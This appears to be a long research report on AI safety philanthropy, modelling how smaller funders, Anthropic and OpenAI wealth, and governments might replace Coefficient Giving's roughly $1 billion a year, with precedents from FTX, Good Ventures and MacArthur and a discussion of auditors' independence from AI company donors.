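| Tactical Opportunities Fund grants made through Manifund | 3 | 554 |
| Longview gives only as much as in 2025 | 140 | 414 |
| Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August | 40 | 374 |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund gives $25 million, not $40 million | 15 | 359 |

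The smaller funders therefore probably have between about $359 million and $554 million of their own to give. The lower figure is rather pessimistic, since Longview expects 2026 to be substantially bigger than 2025. To replace Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, they would have to give 2.8 times as much even at the higher figure, and 3.8 times as much at the lower one. Some of the money also goes to other causes. About $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million went to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

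### Funds that shrank or never grew

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the main places an unknown researcher could apply for a first grant. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, worth about $5–6 million annually. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026.

The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, so lack of money does not seem to have been the main reason. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, explains that its managers worked part-time and had other work they thought was more useful. Many of the grants he most wanted to make also created legal work and risk for the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals, companies and groups working close to politics. Over time, he started to shape his choices around what the charity could easily handle. A large donor who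 wanted to fund unusual projects through an existing charity could face the same problem.

The Long-Term Future Fund had also relied on Open Philanthropy. EA Funds (2023), which ran the fund, reported that it and Open Philanthropy had overlapping staff and were trying to separate. The fund's chair had joined Open Philanthropy and planned to step down as chair. As part of the separation, Open Philanthropy agreed to match donations to the fund, and by December 2023 it had paid the full $3.5 million it had offered.

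EA Funds has replaced an older fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and started with about $1 million. Its policy is to keep most grants below $150,000. By November 2026, it had not published any grants. It may eventually do the old fund's job well, but it isn't meant to support large organizations.

Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, a charity that directs smaller donors' money, had relied on both closing funds to choose its grants for reducing catastrophic risks. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that it approached eight possible replacements for evaluation, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready. It will probably have to hold much of the money it has received since October until after its next evaluations in early 2027.

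The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, never became a large funder of AI safety. It once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to the field, but Manifund believes this never happened, and the foundation has removed the figure from its website. Totals of promised funding will probably include some money that is never given.

### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

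Coefficient Giving's staff think the field needs more grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimated that there were perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Coefficient Giving's 43 AI grant staff are probably at least half of them.

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that a shortage of grantmakers was keeping money from being spent. He wrote that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, the millions that person would have directed usually go unspent for another year. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

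The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He added that SFF's part-time evaluators, of whom he was one in 2024, study the field for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if they do this well, and that SFF should stop if they don't.

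Muehlhauser replied that good organizations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want more of their money to come from other donors. Others could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some realized soon after receiving a grant that they needed more, and others are waiting for staff to review them. He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, which takes much less time than creating organizations, and that creating organizations would be a large part of his new hires' work.

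Only the last two of Muehlhauser's reasons are about a lack of staff. The first two would apply even if Coefficient Giving had twice as many grantmakers. But Alexander's example is also weak, because the grants were small. In 2025, SFF recommended about $2.8 million in total for Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Deciding to give METR $548,000 is much easier than deciding whether to give it another $10 million, because a mistake wastes less money and METR is less likely to change its plans around the grant.

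Other experienced grantmakers think something else is scarcer than staff. Parikh doubts that evaluation time is the main limit on spending billions well. He would rather see the field get better at noticing important ideas that others have missed. EA Funds thinks there are too few organizations and founders. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that it had too few grantmakers but was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

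Outside Coefficient Giving, evaluators often find more good projects than their donors will pay for. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended beyond Tallinn's contribution, in the hope that other donors would fund them. In a 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects.

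Coefficient Giving is short of staff mainly because it has so much money to give away. If that money disappeared, the most urgent job would be to keep existing organizations open. Part-time evaluators could do much of this work, because they already know many of the organizations and could see from Coefficient Giving's past decisions which ones it trusted. The shortage of grantmakers would become a serious obstacle again if a new donor wanted to spend $1 billion a year on creating organizations as well as renewing old grants.

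### Dollars per staff member

Manifund estimated how many full-time staff each funder has working on AI safety, which allows a comparison of how much money each funder moves per person. The estimates include a share of operations staff in some cases and exclude part-time evaluators. The last column uses expected giving in 2026.

| Funder | Staff | $ million per staff member |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | 40.0 |
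| Lightcone Commons | 2 | 22.5 |
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | 13.3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | 11.1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 1 | 11.0 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | 10.0 |
| Macroscopic | 11 | 9.1 |
| Astralis Foundation | 12 | 8.3 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 | 6.4 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 2 | 5.0 |
| Manifund | 2 | 4.0 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4.0 |
| **The eleven smaller funders together** | **62** | **9.7** |

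Coefficient Giving moves more money per person than most of the other funders, even though it also creates organizations. It can do this because its grants are much bigger, averaging about $1.8 million in 2025, compared with $390,000 at SFF. Lightcone Commons looks more efficient than it is because the table leaves out its 15 part-time evaluators. Manifund's figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund may be too high, which would make that fund look more efficient than it is too.

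If the eleven smaller funders took on another $1 billion a year without hiring anyone, each staff member would have to grant about $26 million a year, twice as much as at Coefficient Giving. They could manage this only by making much larger grants. $1 billion would pay for over 2,500 grants a year at SFF's average grant size in 2025, but about 570 at Coefficient Giving's average. The obvious way to save time would be to make large grants to well-known organizations, so new and unusual projects would probably have the most trouble getting funded.

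### Coefficient Giving's staff without Good Ventures

If Good Ventures stopped funding AI safety, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers could turn to the other donors they already advise. Muehlhauser wrote that there were dozens of them, some of whom could give billions. On October 30, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Joe Huston would lead an expansion of its advice to major philanthropists.

Paying the 75 staff should not be hard. At a guess, each would cost $300,000 a year including overheads, for a total of $22.5 million a year. A 5% fee like the one at Lightcone Commons would cover this once the new donors were giving $450 million a year. A single donor could also pay for the whole team for a few years while deciding what to fund.

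Keeping Coefficient Giving's grantmakers together might be harder. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation would surely want to hire some of them, and grantmakers already move between funders. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, for example, previously ran AI grantmaking at Astralis. If the team moved to different funders, the field would keep much of their experience but could lose the confidential information about grantees that Coefficient Giving has gathered since 2015.

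The staff would also have less freedom than they do now, because 20 new donors might each want their own explanation and reach different conclusions. This would matter little when renewing a grant to a well-known organization, which could survive losing a few donors. It would matter much more when the staff were trying to persuade someone to leave a good job and start an organization, since that person would want to know that the funding was already secured.

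## Whether other money would arrive in time

Optimists and pessimists about a withdrawal by Coefficient Giving mostly agree that enough money exists to replace its funding, but they disagree about how soon that money would arrive. The timing matters because nonprofits have to pay their staff every month.

Optimists can point to how quickly AI company employees are getting rich. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht expected them to be looking for ways to spend money on AI policy within a year. Berger has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW notes that his projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and Anthropic has since done so.

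The pessimists can reply that lock-ups delay the first gifts and that many donors will wait for years anyway. They can also cite Leicht, who thinks only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use the money, so the new donors might give those groups more than they can spend well or hold off altogether.

Past funding withdrawals are better evidence than either side's expectations. The FTX Future Fund suddenly stopped making grants in 2022, Good Ventures stopped funding certain kinds of work in 2024, and the MacArthur Foundation ended its nuclear security funding after giving grantees three years to prepare.

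### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. It had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune (2022), a pace of roughly $300 million a year. Only part of the money was for AI safety. One $10 million grant, for example, went to HelixNano, a vaccine startup.

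Grantees got no notice. On November 11, 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff announced they had resigned. Some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The people trying to repay were worried about clawbacks. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company to try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed, which for FTX meant payments since mid-August 2022. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that in early February 2023, FTX asked people it had paid to return the money by the end of the month. The request did not name the Future Fund, and by April none of the fund's grantees had received a formal demand.

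FTX had two years to file claims. That deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Until then, a cautious grantee with FTX money in the bank could not be sure of keeping it.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to step in, and within weeks it invited affected grantees to apply if their work fitted its programs on long-term risks. Organizations with other income could also draw on that. When a related foundation put on hold the grant payments it owed ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, in April 2023 and April 2024, ProPublica's leaders promised their staff that they would use other resources to continue the work. It is much harder to say how many small projects ended, because a researcher who gives up and takes another job leaves little public record.

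If Good Ventures stopped funding abruptly, grantees would lose support as suddenly as they did when FTX collapsed in 2022. They could almost certainly keep the money they had already received, because no bankrupt company would be trying to recover it. But the loss would be worse in one way, because the field's largest funder, which could still help in 2022, would be the one leaving. That funder also already knew many of the grantees stranded in 2022, while a new donor in 2027 might not know the grantees who needed money.

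Donors who might replace Open Philanthropy could also lose their fortunes, as FTX's founder did. Many people had planned their work around his money, though his company was only three years old. Fraud on that scale seems much less likely at Anthropic, which now has to publish audited accounts, but the value of a pledge of Anthropic shares still depends on their price when they are sold.

### Good Ventures' narrowing in 2024

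In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, although it still paid for most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. The AI-related work it dropped included right-of-center think tanks, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, outreach to high school students, and the community around LessWrong, an online forum where people were discussing AI risk long before the subject became popular.

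The amount lost is hard to establish because nobody can list the grants Open Philanthropy would otherwise have made. An organization with two years left on a grant had much more time to prepare than one about to apply for a renewal.

The best evidence on how hard it was to replace the money comes from an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, who guessed that the affected groups could get only about 25% of the philanthropic money available for AI safety. The evaluator also estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round.

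The fund responded quickly. It had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in the round, but gave over $19 million because there were so many good applicants. It also published a list of groups that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. After reading the evaluator's appeal for more donors, one OpenAI shareholder sold $200,000 more of their shares than they otherwise would have, to donate the money quickly.

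By 2025, the fund had increased its main round to $34 million, but Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many of that year's good applicants were outgrowing the evaluators' ability to support them.

At least some of the affected groups survived. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, faced a major shortfall in late 2024 but was healthy enough by July 2026 to launch Lightcone Commons. Research on digital minds also has new funders, Macroscopic and Longview. But survivors are easier to find than groups that closed or never started, so these examples probably make the outcome look better than it was.

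This is encouraging evidence about a narrow cut. Other funders replaced a useful part of the money within a year or two, mostly because they already liked the work that Good Ventures had dropped. But the sums would be larger today. If Good Ventures dropped subjects that receive 5% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments, the gap would be $50 million a year, more than the $34 million that Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. The fund's other main donor is now Moskovitz, who might not want to use it to support work he had just stopped funding through Good Ventures.

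### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest in America, had supported work on reducing nuclear risks since the 1980s. At the end of 2020 it decided to stop, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It emailed its grantees in February 2021. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees had three years to prepare, during which MacArthur spent another $30 million on the field.

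Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, calculated that MacArthur had been giving about $15 million a year, or 32% of the roughly $47 million that private donors gave to nuclear issues annually. But total funding was already falling, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $49.8 million in 2019 and $33.5 million in 2020, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. If MacArthur gave its usual $15 million in 2020, it supplied about 45% of that year's total.

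MacArthur left because it no longer expected to reach its goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material worldwide and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur's board saw evidence of grantees' impact in many areas, but no longer saw how their work would achieve that goal. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, told Inside Philanthropy that it can be unrealistic to expect such a change within five or ten years. A funder of AI safety could lose patience in the same way, since nobody can say how much safer a decade of grants has made AI.

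Longview, the main new funder, expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. Toma predicted in June 2022 that this would reduce the funding gap after 2023 to about $5 million a year. She was much more worried about losing experts, and had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and possibly irreversible brain drain.

While winding down its nuclear program, MacArthur gave $12.8 million in flexible support to ten of the field's core organizations. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of them had found some replacement money by the end, which could mean any amount, and that most of the ten doubted they could carry on as before. It names no organization that had closed, but a few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to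 leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

The evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, so they could not see what happened after the last grants ran out. Organizations that had relied less on MacArthur were calmer. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, was surprised by the exit but described his group as "very stable" and said it would adjust.

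MacArthur's exit is the closest precedent for an announced taper. MacArthur was the largest foundation left in its field and gave its grantees more warning than most funders would, but money was still scarcer afterward. Coefficient Giving supplies an even larger share of its field, between 54% and 72% by the calculations from Manifund's list. A newcomer that replaced two-thirds of Coefficient Giving's funding, as Longview planned to do for MacArthur's, would need to give about $670 million a year.

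Unlike nuclear security, AI safety has a large group of newly rich donors who worry about it. That makes replacement of the lost funding far more likely, perhaps even within a three-year taper. But AI safety could lose its people faster than nuclear security did, because AI companies would hire many of them as soon as their jobs looked insecure.

MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan concretely from the start for how its funding will end, tell grantees about the plan clearly, and keep coordinating with the foundations that remain. These lessons would apply to AI safety.

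### Who depends on AI shares

None of these precedents shows what would happen if the old funder and its likely successors lost their money at the same time. Whether that happens depends on how much of their wealth is in AI shares.

Moskovitz and Tuna are less financially exposed to AI companies than most of their likely successors. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that in late 2025 Moskovitz had a personal fortune of about $11 billion, and he and Tuna had another $10 billion in Good Ventures and more in donor-advised funds. Neither they nor the foundation owned any of OpenAI. Their stake in Anthropic, which came from a 2021 funding round, was estimated at $500 million in mid-November 2025.

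That stake has probably grown a lot. If the estimate used Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the same percentage of the company would be worth about $4.4 billion at a valuation of $1.6 trillion. New share issues will have reduced the percentage, and the nonprofit vehicle that holds the stake may have sold some of it, so $3 billion to $4 billion is a reasonable guess. That would be roughly 15% of their combined wealth.

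Most of Moskovitz's personal fortune is in Meta. Meta develops AI models and spends heavily on data centers, but it earns its money from advertising, so its shares would probably fall less than Anthropic's in an AI crash. But they lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. If everything Moskovitz and Tuna owned halved in value, they would have a little over $10 billion, enough for about five years of giving at Coefficient Giving's 2026 pace.

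Coefficient Giving also has investments in AI and biosecurity. In October 2026, it promised future equity from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). So AI safety would not receive all the gains if these investments did well.

Tallinn may be much more exposed to Anthropic. He led its 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and a Swiss organization that later became Macroscopic also invested. Four of the philanthropic funders on Manifund's list are therefore linked to the same round. Any of these investors may have sold since, and the current size of Tallinn's stake is not public, so the share of his giving that depends on it is unknown.

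The figures are much clearer for the largest potential successors. The table gives approximate values in billions of dollars, using Anthropic's price on November 23, 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's October 2025 valuation.

| Source of future giving | Value of AI shares | After an 80% fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Foundation | 130 | 26 |
| Anthropic founders' promise | 118 | 24 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 74 | 15 |
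| Anthropic employees' pledges, with matches | 70 | 14 |
| **Total** | **392** | **78** |

Almost all the wealth in this table is in shares of two companies that sell similar products and compete for the same customers. Investors could lose confidence in one and not the other, but bad news about the whole industry would hurt both.

Governments are the least exposed, though a recession would reduce their tax revenue too. Astralis is partly protected because it refuses money from AI companies, but its donors could still own other technology shares, as could Longview's clients.

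### What an 80% fall would do

Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026) how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen had collected comments from about five people who knew the subject. One thought the probability was "not that low" and reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

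This is weak evidence for any particular number, but such falls do happen. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many companies in it did far worse. Anthropic's value is hard to estimate even without a crash. In October, two prediction markets valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*, a quarter more than it was worth on November 23.

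An 80% fall from $1.6 trillion would undo about nine months of growth and leave Anthropic worth $320 billion, slightly less than in February 2026. The four sources in the table would still have $78 billion, and replacing Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding would take 1.3% of that each year. But after a crash, the owners of that money might not want to give it away. An employee who had just lost most of their wealth might well wait for the price to recover before giving anything, and a foundation would probably honor its existing commitments before making new ones.

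One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding could then be much less valuable. If AI companies lost most of their value because their models had stopped improving, the most dangerous systems would be further away, and the field would have more time to wait for new donors.

That reasoning holds only if a technical stall caused the fall. Prices could also collapse because cheap open models had taken the companies' customers. AI would then be as capable as before, and many more people would have it. Chen thought a crash would probably mean slower progress, but gave another exception, which was that the government might shut Anthropic down in favor of a competitor. In both cases, safety research would be at least as useful as now.

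Even a real stall in AI progress might be temporary. If progress resumed after three years, the field would need the researchers it had lost, and many of them would have settled into other careers. Some Anthropic employees also told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, which would make replacement money scarcer. The commenter was not sure they were right.

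### Three illustrations of a $1 billion gap

The calculations below illustrate how much the kind of withdrawal matters. They are not forecasts, and most of the inputs are guesses. Coefficient Giving has not announced such a cut.

All three scenarios start in January 2027 and last three years. The field needs $1 billion a year from Coefficient Giving or its successors, and money that arrives late cannot pay for earlier years. Only giving above 2026 levels counts as replacement money.

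In the first two scenarios, AI companies keep their November 2026 valuations, and the new money comes from these sources:

- Anthropic's employees give away 1% of their $70 billion in pledges and matches in the first year, 3% in the second and 5% in the third. The founders give away none of their $118 billion in the first year, 1% in the second and 2% in the third. AI safety gets 15% of all these gifts.
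- The OpenAI Foundation adds $50 million, then $150 million, then $250 million.
- The smaller philanthropies, which start with $450 million a year of their own, give 20% more in the first year, 30% more in the second and 40% more in the third.
- Governments and AI companies together give outside organizations an additional $20 million, then $50 million, then $100 million.

The first-year figures are low because of the lock-ups. Smaller funders can decide faster, but their programs are small. For example, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic promise final decisions within eight weeks in their joint call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), but expect to award only about $10 million.

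In the third scenario, AI company values fall by 80%. Anthropic's employees and founders then have a fifth as much to give and give it away at half the earlier rates, with 15% still going to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation adds nothing, the smaller philanthropies give 20% less than in 2026, and the increase from governments and AI companies is half as large. The table shows the resulting change in funding from each source, in millions of dollars.

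| Source | Valuations intact: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | 80% fall: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's founders and employees | 105 | 492 | 879 | 11 | 49 | 88 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 50 | 150 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller philanthropies | 90 | 135 | 180 | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Governments and AI companies | 20 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| **Total** | **265** | **827** | **1,409** | **−69** | **−16** | **48** |

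In the taper, Coefficient Giving pays $667 million in the first year and $333 million in the second, then stops. In the other two scenarios, it pays nothing from the start. The next table shows how much of the $1 billion would be missing each year, in millions.

| Scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Taper, valuations intact | 68 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Abrupt stop, valuations intact | 735 | 173 | 0 | 908 |
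| Abrupt stop after an 80% fall | 1,069 | 1,016 | 952 | 3,037 |

On these assumptions, a taper would do the field little damage. An abrupt stop would cost it almost three-quarters of the $1 billion in the first year, even though there would be more than enough new money by the third. Many organizations could not stay open that long, and the new donors would then have to pay to rebuild what had closed.

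After a crash in AI shares, the other funders would replace none of the lost money overall, and cuts by the smaller philanthropies would push the gap slightly above $1 billion at first. This is the most extreme of the three scenarios because it assumes that Moskovitz and Tuna would stop giving entirely, when they could probably afford to continue on a smaller scale. If they kept giving half as much, the annual gap would be $500 million smaller.

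The results for the first two scenarios depend heavily on Anthropic's donors. If AI safety got 5% of their gifts instead of 15%, the three-year shortfall would rise to $483 million under a taper and about $1.5 billion under an abrupt stop. If their donations all came a year later, the shortfalls would be $400 million and $1.4 billion. So a taper would still be much less harmful than an abrupt stop if the new donors turned out to be slow or less interested in AI safety.

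The crash scenario depends more on how donors react. If Anthropic's founders and employees returned to their normal rate of giving by the third year and gave half of their donations to AI safety, they would provide $586 million that year instead of $88 million. They would have to still consider safety work important after their company had lost most of its value.

If Open Philanthropy stopped its funding abruptly, an early donor could make a large difference. An extra $100 million would increase the replacement money by 38% in the first year but by only 7% in the third. The OpenAI Foundation is one of the few candidates that could provide that much in early 2027 without waiting for Anthropic's lock-up to end.

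## Which money independent critics and auditors can accept

Money doesn't help an organization that has to refuse it, even if it arrives in time. Anthropic's founders, its employees and its Public Benefit Fund hold or have promised about $262 billion for charity, far more than Good Ventures has. But a nonprofit that checks Anthropic's safety claims can't take much of that money without giving people a reason to doubt its findings. A university group that studies the theory of machine learning doesn't have this problem. Auditors, journalists and some policy groups may find money from an AI company, its staff or a government much less useful than the same amount from Good Ventures.

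### How a donation can cost credibility

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, asks its staff to imagine publishing every conflict of interest behind an assessment and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment" (policy quoted in Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). If an auditor concluded that a new Anthropic model was safe to release, and a third of the auditor's budget came from Anthropic employees whose shares would rise if the release went well, many reasonable outsiders would trust the conclusion less, even if every test was sound.

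Journalists have similar worries about governments. The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, avoids donations from government bodies, political parties and anonymous donors, and names everyone who gives at least $5,000 a year. A newsroom that investigates how officials regulate AI would have trouble justifying a grant from those officials.

Policy groups can lose access as well as credibility. In its October 2025 essay, Open Philanthropy argued that money is "less fungible" in policy work than in direct services, because a group's funders affect its influence. For example, a Republican senator's staff might ignore a good proposal from a think tank whose main donor supports Democrats.

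An employee's gift can be hard to separate from the company. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the biggest political spenders on the industry's side. He and his wife give in a "personal capacity", while OpenAI claims it is staying out of the midterm elections. A junior engineer who gives $500 is a very different case, but an auditor still has to decide which employees' gifts to accept.

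### Whose gifts are allowed

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" extend the rule to grants that employees recommend from donor-advised funds.

METR's rule on donations from AI company employees seems to have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated post, METR's founder, Barnes, described it as open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, but that in practice it was usually much stricter. By November, the ban covered every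 employee. METR gave up these donations just as AI company employees were becoming very rich. That is a real sacrifice because, according to Barnes, fundraising limited METR's hiring at a time when AI companies' pay was rising quickly.

The table compares METR's policy with those of several other organizations.

| Organization | What it does | Money from AI companies | Employees' personal gifts |
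|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI agents | Refuses it, but uses free model access | Refuses them |
| Tarbell Center | Trains and funds journalists | Refuses it | Currently refuses them |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools donors' money | Refuses it | Refuses them |
| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress | Accepts it for projects | No ban on its funders page |
| FAR AI | Researches AI safety | Charges for consulting | No published policy in March 2026 |

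The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer checked in March. The new wealth can therefore probably fund a lot of ordinary safety research, but it is much less usable for people who evaluate the companies or report on them.

These organizations split differently over government money. METR accepts donations from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Epoch AI has done paid work for both the AI Office and the British government. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no money from governments or from political parties active in AI policy, so it could not pass an increase in public funding on to grantees.

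Epoch AI works for AI companies but sets limits on that work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether the results will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients. *We are committed to transparency*, a page on FAR AI's website, gives the same reason for FAR AI's consulting fees.

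Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, hoping to have more money when its work matters most. That would be a bad idea for an auditor, which would profit whenever a model it had approved sold well. The practice is easier to defend at Epoch, which makes no policy recommendations and mostly publishes data.

Company money has still hurt Epoch's credibility. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and critics objected that Epoch had disclosed this too late. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's results on the problems but admitted that Epoch couldn't vouch for them until it had finished its own evaluation. Epoch now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and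 data access agreements with the industry.

An organization may also reject money because of the intermediary that handled it. The Tarbell Center (2025) raised $28,650 through Manifund's website, then returned it in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the collapse of FTX. Few organizations would return money for that reason during a funding crisis.

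All three outright bans depend on where a donor works, not on what the donor owns. As worded on its donation page, METR's rule would stop a new Anthropic employee with hardly any shares from giving $1,000, but not a former employee with $20 million in shares. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, the people behind those funders, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. A ban on money from shareholders would be more consistent, but METR could lose some of its most reliable donors.

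### The case for taking employees' money

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, saw a complication because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

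Karnofsky's remark describes a conflict of interest, but it also suggests that plenty of money is available to reviewers who accept that conflict. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, an auditor that refused this money might have to dismiss half its staff. The remaining staff would be just as independent, but they would examine fewer models and miss more problems. Someone who wants dangerous models caught might reasonably prefer a large auditor with a disclosed conflict to a much smaller one with none.

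These donors also understand the work they would be funding. An Anthropic engineer knows which tests an unsafe model can easily pass and which internal records an outsider should ask to see. This is why Wenar would welcome such gifts. A retired banker with the same amount of money would need years to learn as much, or would have to trust an adviser.

Some employees of AI companies also seem willing to accept limits on their employers. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that is very hostile to the AI safety movement, reports that 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to slow the development of automated AI. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than funding an auditor whose report could delay a product, but it is some evidence that employees don't always put their shares first.

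Competition could also help, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI each have a commercial reason to fund tough scrutiny of the other company. An auditor with donors at both would be under less pressure to favor either. But Anthropic's staff have promised far more money than anyone at OpenAI, so such an auditor would probably get much more of its funding from them.

### Whether they would fund work that slows their company

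A commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Critics see signs of this hesitancy in Karnofsky's argument for measures that reduce risk without slowing AI companies down. He may think that companies are more likely to adopt such measures. But Anthropic's shareholders would benefit if he were right, so a donor with billions of dollars in shares has a strong incentive to agree with him.

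Donations from Anthropic employees could, over a few years, move the field toward work that suits the company, even if every donor chose honestly and nobody ordered an auditor to hide anything. Suppose ten employees each choose between a group that helps Anthropic test its models and one that wants a legal limit on training larger ones. If eight choose the first group, it hires more people and becomes the obvious choice for the next donor.

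Tallinn's giving is evidence against the strongest version of this charge. He invested in Anthropic, yet Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities for restricting AI. Shareholders can evidently fund work that might lower the value of their shares. But Tallinn was rich before he invested and doesn't work at Anthropic. An employee who funded a campaign to stop the company's next model would also have to face colleagues and managers.

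The charge therefore seems mostly right about campaigns to slow or stop AI development, and less convincing about audits. Many of Anthropic's employees probably want to know if their models are dangerous. But an auditor also has to convince people who don't know or trust those employees. The same commenter warned that groups accepting the money could look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

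### How independent Good Ventures is

Good Ventures has its own ties to AI companies. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation in 2017. Tuna said they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer profit personally from the stake, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

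Outsiders cannot verify the size of this stake. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites an upper limit from Forbes of 0.8% of the company. At the November 23 price, that would be worth about $13 billion, which is several times the $3 billion to $4 billion that Forbes's 2025 estimate implies and more than a third of what the couple have left to give. The true figure may be much lower.

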